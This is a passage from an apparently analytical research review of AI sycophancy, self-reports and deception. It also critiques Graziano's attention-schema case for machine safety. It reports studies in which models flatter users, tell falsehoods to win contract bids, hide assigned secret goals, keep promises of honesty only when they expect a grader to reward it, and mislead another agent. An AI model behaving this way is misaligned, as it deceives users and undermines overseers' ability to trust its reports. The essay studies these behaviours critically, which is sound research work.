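Here *β* is how hard training pushes the model towards high scores. The middle term, *q*(1 − *q*), corresponds to variation in evolution, since training can't strengthen an answer the model never gives. It is 0.25 if half the answers agree with the user but about 0.02 if only 2% do, so the same reward changes behaviour about a thirteenth as much in the second case.

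To measure the last term, they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many questions in which a user expressed a false belief, and scored the answers with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. So human approval favoured the truth on most of these questions.

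*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also finds that people's preference for validating answers is small on average, and often largest where agreement is appropriate. Models may also pick up some of the flattery before they are trained on human ratings. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether models are sycophantic after pretraining, and argues that this is partly because of how those studies measured sycophancy. A model may change its answer because the user swayed it more or because it already held the answer less firmly, and later training mostly affects how firmly it holds the answer.

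Users seem to penalise candour more than they reward extra flattery. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy questions or drafted emails with one of four versions of the same model. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions, the version told to prioritise accuracy was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6%, and the most flattering version 8.7%. Yet participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate either flattering version significantly higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one already agreed with them so much. However, their conversations were about opinions and emails, so they may have disliked the accurate version's manner while still caring about facts.

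*Sycophantic Praise* (2026) provides the clearest sign that models flatter less when their praise can be checked. Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised users more than their answers deserved in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning, but in only 1.3% on economics and 0.3% on chemistry, where answers are right or wrong. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash overpraised moral reasoning more often, in 53.9% and 67.7% of responses. This pattern fits the prediction, but it is also harder to say how much praise a moral argument deserves.

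OpenAI withdrew some updates that flattered users too much, according to *Position* (2026), and Shapira and colleagues cite reports that attributed the problem to overweighting short-term feedback. They suspect that the bias is worst when the person who asks a question also rates the answer, as in products that learn from their own users' ratings, because someone with a false belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it.

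### Training on an audience's choices

In a competition, a model has to win over an audience against a rival. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the winning messages. The table shows the results for a version of the training in which the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message. Another AI model judged which messages were false or misleading.

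| | Wins against its untrained self | Misleading before | Misleading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Misleading messages became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. Human readers chose the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. But most of the increases in misleading messages were small in absolute terms, and Llama's posts became more accurate while winning more often.

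The paper's abstract makes the link between sales and deception look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3% gain, misleading pitches rose by only 5.7%. Qwen's misleading pitches rose by 57% with that same method, while its sales hardly changed. The experiment supports the view that training on an audience's choices can make models less honest, but not the view that dishonesty increases sales.

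### Bidding for a contract

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai et al., 2026) comes closer to self-reports, because its agents had to describe their own abilities. In 50 invented scenarios, two AI agents bid for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder charges $3,500 but needs 21 days, while the other needs 10 days but charges $6,500, so neither can truthfully promise everything the client wants. GPT-4o played both the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, who saw the truth about them.

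After a contest, an agent learned the result, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once, but its network did not change. The table shows how six models did before and after this revision when nobody had mentioned deception to them.

| | Won before | Won after | Told at least one falsehood before | Told at least one falsehood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 44% | 88% | 94% |
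| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% | 20% | 84% | 92% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% | 32% | 88% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 86% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 90% | 96% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges through competition and becomes "an evolutionarily stable strategy", one that no rival strategy can displace once everyone uses it, but a single revision by a single bidder can't show that. The agents also lied in most contests before they had learned anything, probably because the scenarios gave them little chance of winning honestly. On average, their wins rose more than sixfold while the share of contests with a falsehood rose only from 88% to 94%, so much of the gain may have come from better pitches.

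Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The client is instructed to choose one of the two bidders, so bidders should win half the time on average. Yet before the revision, no model won more than 12% of its single-message contests in either position, and it is unclear who won the rest. In single-message contests, the share of contests with a falsehood should also equal the share of messages with a falsehood, but for GPT-5 the paper reports 94% and 64%. The judging seems sounder. In 50 contests, human experts agreed with the client's choice 96% of the time and mostly agreed with the auditor about which messages were deceptive.

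Ying and colleagues then compared three kinds of guidance for the revision, using three of the models, ten scenarios and instructions that allowed deception. They asked agents to reflect freely in the neutral version, warned them that lying would ruin their reputation in the honest version, and urged them to win "at all costs" in the deceptive version. Gemini won every contest with honest guidance, which is in tension with the paper's subtitle, *When Agents Evolve, Deception Wins*. However, Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per contest with honest guidance, compared with about 3.7 with neutral guidance. The researchers attribute the increase to the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of false claims, so either the guidance failed or the measure is unreliable.

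Deceptive strategies transferred better than honest ones. When agents applied a strategy developed in one scenario to nine others, Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive guidance, while Qwen won 67% of the time with honest guidance.

### Do the bidders fool themselves?

The researchers also asked the agents whether they had been deceptive and compared their answers with the auditor's. Agents given neutral or honest guidance recognised every falsehood the auditor had found, but with deceptive guidance Gemini recognised 67% and Qwen 70%. Ying and colleagues call the denials self-deception and suggest that the agents were resolving a conflict between winning and their safety training.

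A simpler explanation is that agents told to win at all costs kept lying when asked about their lies, which would be impression management. Each bidder's instructions contained the truth about its price and schedule, so it didn't need to forget the truth or stop believing it in order to lie. Some agents also disagreed only about what to call their behavior. Kimi, for example, admitted giving misleading information but called it "bluffing". And if competition alone produced self-deception, some should have appeared under neutral guidance, where agents were also trying to win, but none did.

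A better test would give the agents a reason to be accurate. After winning the contract, the slow bidder could privately choose a delivery date and pay a penalty for missing it. If it chose 21 days, it still knew the truth, whereas 14 would mean it might have come to rely on its own sales pitch. Even then, the false belief would be about the role the agent was playing, not the model's own tendencies.

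### Rewarding honest self-reports

Developers can also raise the reward for admitting a fault. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a separate "confession" after the main answer. The reward for an honest confession does not depend on how well the model did the task, so the model loses no reward by admitting to a shortcut. This removes most of the gap between *F* and *H*. The models reportedly left little of their misbehaviour out of the confessions.

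Training a model to admit wrong answers can also make it more likely to admit secret goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it long tasks with a secret goal, such as getting a user's email address, and told it to keep the goal confidential. The original model always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model almost always admitted it and falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases where it had none.

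The trained model was more candid, but it pursued its secret goals as successfully as before. It was also reporting instructions it could still read, which requires much less self-knowledge than estimating how often it gives in to pressure. Asking whether its conduct was harmful worked less well, perhaps because earlier training had taught it not to describe itself as harmful.

It is harder for a model to report a tendency that training has built into it. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, built a small add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned. The add-on detected all seven behaviours they tested and produced about half as many invented reports as the earlier introspection adapters.

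A model's confession can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes a Llama model that admitted to four traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since one of the traits was inventing citations, which ordinary models sometimes do.

Rewarded honesty may also last only as long as the model expects the reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of OpenAI's o3 on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty, and others described the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing a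 task.

| Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded | Finishing the task | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Version from early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Version from late in training | 87% | 9% |

Further training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it expected the grader to reward. These versions had received no safety training, so the result may not hold for models the public uses. Still, it suggests that developers should test self-reports in settings where the model has no reason to expect a reward for honesty.

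### Does talk of deception outrun the evidence?

Some researchers think words such as "scheming" and "self-deception" overstate what AI systems do. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and many people thought she had invented a phrase. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in AI research, including reliance on striking anecdotes, weak control conditions and language that assumes the AI has a mind. They ask for better experiments because they take the risk of scheming seriously.

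*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* uses two coins to show how a system can give a false denial without deception. One coin decides whether the system trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this. A quarter of the time the system will trade and deny it, which looks like a cover-up even though the two tosses are independent. To show deception, researchers would need to find that the system prefers false answers when they bring an advantage. It should deny trades it made more readily than it admits to trades it didn't make. In some of the paper's experiments, a model's preference for a false answer did depend on what the listener knew, which independent coin tosses wouldn't explain. Even then, the aim may come from the prompt. The bidding agents were told to win, and some were allowed to lie, so their lies don't show that a wish to deceive arose in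 the models.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, distinguish misleading answers that are side effects of training from those a system gives because misleading someone serves its goal. They think most sycophancy is probably a side effect. There is even less evidence that models deceive themselves as people do. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of politically motivated reasoning on models with no assigned persona, and the models did not reproduce the human pattern. Shi and colleagues also surveyed 50 tests of AI deception and found that few examine what models say about their own abilities, which is the evidence most needed to answer this question.

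The criticism is weaker against experiments with good controls, such as Bottman and Oblomkov's random rewards or the opposite sets of documents that o3 received. It also matters little to someone who buys a watch case because a model made up its material, as a model did in one of El and Zou's sales pitches. But it matters to developers, because if flattering self-reports are a side effect of training, changing what raters reward may be enough to correct them. If a model flatters itself in pursuit of a goal, Shi and colleagues argue, developers would have to constrain the goal as well.

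## Does a self-serving origin undercut the case that aware machines would be kinder?

Most of the methods described so far try to make AI more honest by changing what training rewards, but Michael Graziano, who proposed the attention schema theory, wants to change what AI systems can represent. He thinks a machine that could recognise awareness in itself and in others would treat people better. But if human self-models evolved partly to deceive, building one into a machine could be a mistake.

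### Graziano's argument

The argument starts from people and then moves to machines:

1. The brain controls its attention with the help of a simplified model of attention, and this model leads people to say they are aware.
2. People use the same kind of model to work out what others are aware of.
3. Recognising awareness in others made humans empathetic and cooperative.
4. A similar model would do the same for machines.
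5. Machines without such a model will therefore be sociopaths, and machines with one will be safer.

To explain the first premise, Graziano (2017), in *The Attention Schema Theory*, imagines a robot holding an apple. The robot needs a model of its body to say where its arm is, and a model of its attention to describe its mental relationship to the apple. Attention is the process that strengthens some signals in its brain at the expense of others. The model of attention leaves out neurons and electrical signals, so a robot that relied on it would report that something inside it, with no physical properties, had taken hold of the apple. Graziano calls consciousness "a cartoon sketch of attention".

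His evidence for this premise comes mostly from vision. People can pay attention to something they are not aware of seeing, but their attention is then less stable and adapts less well. We would expect this if awareness came from a model that helps control attention.

The theory explains why a brain or machine would claim to have experiences, but not how anything could have them. The safety argument therefore doesn't depend much on whether computers can be conscious. Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation, and that even AI that only seems conscious is a bad idea. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, finds confident claims dubious both for and against AI consciousness. Whoever is right, engineers could build a machine that models attention and uses the model to predict people.

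The second premise is plausible because attention is a good guide to behaviour. For example, someone who has not noticed a chair is not about to sit in it. Graziano also notes that damage to one region of the brain can leave people unaware of everything on one side of them, and that the same region is active when people think about other minds. He admits that the region is complex and poorly understood.

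Graziano offers much less support for the third premise. In 2017 he called the ability to attribute consciousness "the root of empathy". His 2023 Wall Street Journal essay, as quoted by Futurism, describes consciousness as part of the "tool kit" evolution gave humans to make them prosocial, and says that without it "we would necessarily be sociopaths". AE Studio's *What's Consciousness?* adds the missing step by arguing that people are less inclined to exploit others if they believe those others have experiences like their own. AE Studio is a software company that works with Graziano and has funded some of his research.

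Graziano made a similar case in a 2026 interview. According to the summary in PRISM's *Michael Graziano*, he thinks that companies are building sociopathic machines, and that self-models and an understanding of other minds could make AI "genuinely cooperative rather than merely compliant". He believes current language models represent consciousness as a concept but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. He considers conscious AI a safer choice than "zombie AI".

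Graziano's own account implies that a machine could be aware of itself and still be a sociopath. He accepts that human sociopaths are conscious and attribute awareness to themselves. He says they may know intellectually that other people have minds, but do not automatically perceive them as having minds.

### The experiments behind it

Researchers have tested parts of the fourth premise on small neural networks. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023), teams of agents played two simple games. In GhostRun, agents with a limited view tried to avoid randomly moving ghosts, and each agent lost points for every ghost that anyone on the team could see. In MazeCleaners, two agents shared a reward for cleaning a maze.

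Liu and colleagues compared five ways of connecting an agent's attention to a second network meant to monitor or control it. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the second network learned to predict what the attention mechanism would produce and could switch off parts of that mechanism. This version did best in GhostRun over ten training runs, and also in the maze, but they call the results preliminary and the advantage "marginal". They did not test whether agents represented one another's attention, so the advantage may just have come from agents controlling their own attention better.

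Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, describe the same result more generously, saying that an attention schema "greatly improves performance" when agents have to cooperate. Their own experiment involved no cooperation. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, classify small pictures or judge whether film reviews were favourable. Some networks also had to predict their own internal activity. Training minimised a combined error:

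Total error = *w*₁ × classification error + *w*₂ × (predicted activity − actual activity)²

The prediction and the activity both depend on the network's connections, so training can reduce the second error either by improving the prediction or by making the activity easier to predict. Similarly, a woman who has to predict what she will eat for lunch can study her tastes or order soup every day.

The networks did become simpler. The connections in their final layer varied less in strength, and by one estimate the networks effectively used fewer parameters. Giving self-prediction more weight usually strengthened both effects. Accuracy changed little in most cases, though the smallest digit-recognising networks largely failed to learn their main task when self-prediction had too much weight. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that simpler networks would also be easier for others to predict and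 would therefore make better partners, just as lions hunt better when each can anticipate the others.

Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this suggestion. They trained networks to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Some networks also had an attention schema, with predicting their own attention making up 5% of the training weight. They then recorded the attention patterns of one network, the sender, and made a scrambled copy of each. A second network, the receiver, learned to tell the real patterns from the scrambled ones, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

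| | Receiver with a schema | Receiver without |
|---|---|---|
| Sender with a schema | 80.9% correct | 70.6% correct |
| Sender without | 54.6% correct | 52.8% correct |

Having a schema made a network much easier to read, but only slightly better at reading others. With an ordinary sender, a receiver with a schema gained less than two percentage points. This is a problem for the hope that self-models would help machines understand people, because a network's attention differs even more from a person's than from another network's.

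The schema may not be what made the senders readable. Networks with a schema could also switch some of their attention off completely, and the receivers saw the patterns after this had happened. Patterns with many zeros may be easier to tell from scrambled versions, whether or not the network predicts its own attention. Separating the two explanations would require a network that can switch off its attention but has not learned to predict it. Farrell and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the extra machinery just made the networks better learners in general, since networks with a schema were no better than the others at learning a second picture task.

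In the last experiment, two networks coloured in the same picture over many turns. Neither knew which pixels its partner was about to choose, and both received the same reward:

Reward = (0.5 × new pixels coloured) / (1 + 1.7 × pixels both chose)

Twenty new pixels earned 10 points if the partners did not overlap, but only about 2.3 if they overlapped on two, so each network benefited from predicting the other. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 points on average, about 16% more than the 1.76 earned by pairs in which neither did. Mixed pairs earned 1.91.

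In the mixed pairs, the network with a schema learned to colour few pixels, while its ordinary partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the ordinary network could predict its partner, but not vice versa. This imbalance did no harm because the two shared the reward. If each had kept the points for its own pixels, the same behaviour would have left the network with a schema worse off. The researchers acknowledge that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition.

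None of these agents had any reason to mislead another. In both of Liu's games and in the colouring task, a partner's loss was also the agent's own. In the test of attention patterns, the researchers copied the sender's attention directly, so the sender could not hide anything. The experiments are some evidence that self-models help agents coordinate when they share a goal. They did not test agents with different goals, which is the situation where sociopaths are mainly dangerous.

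### Is the evolutionary story one-sided?

Critics could use the theory of self-deception to raise three objections to Graziano. The mildest is that his account of human evolution includes only the pleasant half. A stronger objection is that the ability to model other minds helps people manipulate each other. The strongest is that a self-model shaped by the need for a good reputation would produce inaccurate reports about itself.

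The mildest objection, that awareness did not evolve only to make people kind, seems correct even if awareness did evolve for social life. If onlookers rewarded apparent generosity, as Alexander argued, selection could have produced real generosity, but it could also have produced people who share food only when others are watching and believe they always share.

A defender of Graziano could reply that deception depends on cooperation. If people rarely told the truth, nobody would listen to them, and liars would gain nothing. This reply works well for lies about character and achievements, but less well for deception in general, since the fighting animals Trivers describes bluff rivals they do not cooperate with. And even if cooperation had to come before deception, awareness need not have caused it.

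People can also cooperate by deceiving others, so the same lie can be kind to one person and mislead another. In *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), 109 children aged three to five played a version of hide-and-seek in which they could lie to benefit someone else. Older children told more of these lies, and the lies were related to understanding that others can hold false beliefs.

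It therefore matters whom a cooperative machine cooperates with. AI agents that read one another easily might work together against the interests of the people they serve. Two such agents would still count as a success in the colouring experiment. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that coordination greatly increases the impact of AI agents, and argues that we do not know when they will coordinate, partly because it is unclear what an agent will count as itself.

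Graziano's timeline weakens both his premise and the objection. In 2017 he proposed that the attention schema first evolved to control attention, perhaps more than half a billion years ago, and that its social uses grew out of this. If so, it originally evolved neither to deceive others nor to make animals kind. On this view, even sharks might have a basic attention schema, though they are not prosocial.

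An earlier version of the theory is more vulnerable to the objection. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, Graziano and Sabine Kastner described awareness as the result of people applying social perception to themselves. If people understood others before they understood themselves, social pressures, including pressure to deceive, could have shaped self-awareness from the beginning.

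### Understanding minds without caring about them

People can use much the same skill for very different aims. A pickpocket, a magician, and a nurse who wants to give a child an injection while the child is looking at a fish tank all have to know what the other person is paying attention to.

Studies of children support the link between understanding minds and lying. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting just before age four. Children who better understood that people want different things, and that people know only what they have had access to, later developed more as liars, as did children with better self-control. Understanding false beliefs did not predict lying in this study.

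Graziano's model is supposed to provide something close to knowledge of who has had access to a fact. A child who has broken a vase needs to work out whether her father saw, just as someone predicting Frank's behaviour needs to know whether Frank has noticed the chair. The review *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* also says that before being dishonest, people have to know or infer what the other person already knows.

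Graziano could answer that manipulators, like sociopaths in his account, know only intellectually that other people have minds. In his view, people care about others because they automatically perceive awareness in them. Some manipulators may indeed have only the intellectual knowledge. But many people who lie, cheat or bully are not sociopaths, and some cruelty depends on recognising awareness, since humiliating someone would be pointless if they could not notice.

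The difference between understanding others and caring about them is clearer in artificial agents, because researchers can set each one independently. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), agents that tracked one another's beliefs collided less and duplicated less work, but these agents, too, were working together. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) used games in which individual and shared interests conflict. Its agents learned to predict their opponents, and a separate setting determined how much weight they gave an opponent's welfare. Cooperation came mainly from that weight rather than from prediction alone.

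Premise 3 therefore needs an extra step. A machine may have to recognise that people have experiences before it can care about those experiences, but recognising them does not make it care. In 2023, Graziano proposed testing whether a computer can tell if it is talking to a human or another computer. His test has the same gap, because a program designed to find human victims for a scam would also need to be good at telling them apart.

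The closest experiment changes how a model represents itself and others, and gives it a reason to mislead someone. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) told language models that they were in a house with a burglar called Bob and that both wanted to steal the same expensive object. When Bob asked which room it was in, the models usually sent him to the wrong one.

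The researchers then gave the models pairs of sentences, one about suggesting a room to "yourself" and the other about suggesting it to Bob. They adjusted each model to make its internal activity more similar for the two sentences.

| Share of answers that misled Bob | Before | When told to be honest | After the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
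| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still identify where Bob thought an object was at least 95% of the time, so they could still tell his knowledge from their own. In a different story, about a treasure hunt, the two larger models completely stopped misleading Bob, but the smallest still misled him almost every time.

This is better evidence for Graziano's general idea than the cooperative games, because here answering honestly meant losing the loot. However, Carauleanu and colleagues made the models respond to a request from Bob more as they would to a request from themselves, rather than giving them an attention schema. That is closer to adding concern for Bob than knowledge about him. The models may also have learned something simpler, such as always naming the room with the expensive object. A version in which Bob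 asks for the cheap object would help rule this out.

### Would the self-model misreport itself?

The strongest objection is that a self-model could make even an otherwise well-meaning machine dangerous. If awareness evolved as part of a flattering self-image, a machine with humanlike awareness might sincerely tell its developers that it was harmless when it was not.

But an attention schema differs from this kind of self-image because it tracks what a system is attending to from moment to moment, not whether the system is fair, clever or trustworthy. It also has to be roughly accurate to be useful for control. It does contain errors, such as its depiction of awareness as non-physical, but Graziano attributes these to missing detail, which need not make the model self-serving.

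An error in a self-model could still benefit its owner. If people are less willing to exploit beings they think are aware, as AE Studio argues, anyone who claims to be aware gains some protection. Selection could have favoured a confident claim for this reason, whatever first produced it. Chatbots could face similar selection if users came to prefer ones that seem to have feelings. To test whether a system's claims depend on reward, researchers could reward it for denying awareness as well as for claiming it. If its claims followed the reward, we could learn little from them about what its self-model contained.

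The origin of human awareness also does not settle how an engineered system will behave. In Premakumar's networks, training would have penalised a flattering prediction like any other mistake. Engineers have also built attention schemas into transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, as in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (2025). The purpose of those schemas is to manage attention more efficiently, which has nothing to do with reputation.

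This reply is a better defense of the attention schema than of what a machine says about itself. A language model could have an accurate model of its attention and still describe its character in whatever way wins approval, much as Kurzban's press secretary speaks for a government whose real plans are held elsewhere. Competition for users could make those descriptions less honest over time. An attention schema would not prevent this unless developers based the descriptions on the schema and checked them.

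A self-serving origin weakens Graziano's proposal only to a limited extent. It undermines the claim that human awareness evolved to make people kind, but engineers could copy the mechanism without copying the evolutionary pressures that produced it. The bigger problem is that modelling minds does not guarantee caring about them, which would be true even if human awareness had evolved entirely for cooperation.

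The experiments suggest a different and perhaps better argument for self-models. Agents that predicted themselves became easier for other networks to read. Being easy to read could hurt an agent in competition, but it helps whoever has to supervise it. A machine that people could read easily would be safer even if it were no kinder. The experiments have not yet tested whether people can read these agents more easily.

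### A game in which misleading pays

A more decisive experiment would put the same kinds of agents in games where their interests partly conflict. Carauleanu and colleagues used a suitable game, Physical Deception. Only the blue agent can observe which of two landmarks is the real goal, so the red agent follows it. In one version, training rewards the blue agent when the red agent ends up near the fake landmark, so the blue agent learns to lure it there by moving towards the fake first. Carauleanu and colleagues report that making the agent's representations of itself and others more alike reduced this behaviour.

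To test Graziano's argument, researchers could add an attention schema and let the blue agent report which landmark it is attending to. Suppose that it earns 10 points if it reaches the goal alone, while a misled partner earns nothing. If both reach the goal, they can gather more between them and each earns 7. Training also gives the blue agent a fraction *w* of its partner's points. Honesty then pays better than lying when

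7 + 7*w* > 10, or *w* > 0.43

| Share of partner's points (*w*) | Honest report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 11.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 14 | 10 |

The existing experiments correspond to the bottom row, where agents share everything and lying only loses points. The interesting cases are those in which *w* is below 0.43. Researchers could compare agents with and without a schema there, and each view predicts a different result:

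| If a schema mainly | Misleading reports | Partners misled | Schema's accuracy about the agent's own attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes agents kinder | Fewer | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Helps agents manipulate | As many or more | More | Unchanged |
| Makes agents easier to read | As many | Fewer | Unchanged |
| Serves the agent's reputation | More | More | Worse |

The last column is possible only because these agents are machines. Researchers can record an agent's real attention, its own prediction of that attention, and its report to its partner, and compare the three more directly than anyone could in people. If only the report is false, the agent is misleading its partner. If the prediction also becomes false in the same direction, and only when lying benefits the agent, its behavior is much closer to self-deception.

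To measure how far the partner was misled, researchers could adapt a method from *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025). Of the five measures of deception tested there, "belief misalignment" matched human judgements best, with a correlation of 0.79. It is based on how far a listener's beliefs end up from the truth.

Any agent that trains for long enough in a game that rewards lying will probably learn to lie, with or without a schema. A more informative experiment would therefore train agents in a cooperative game first, then move them to one with conflict and measure how soon they begin to mislead. It would also need agents that can switch off parts of their attention without predicting it, and agents that lack a schema but receive a larger share of their partner's points. If those last agents were the most honest, developers who want kinder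 machines would do better to work on what the machines value than on what they know about themselves.

People should eventually play the red agent, because Graziano's claim is about how machines would treat humans, and a person may be unable to read a network that another network can read.
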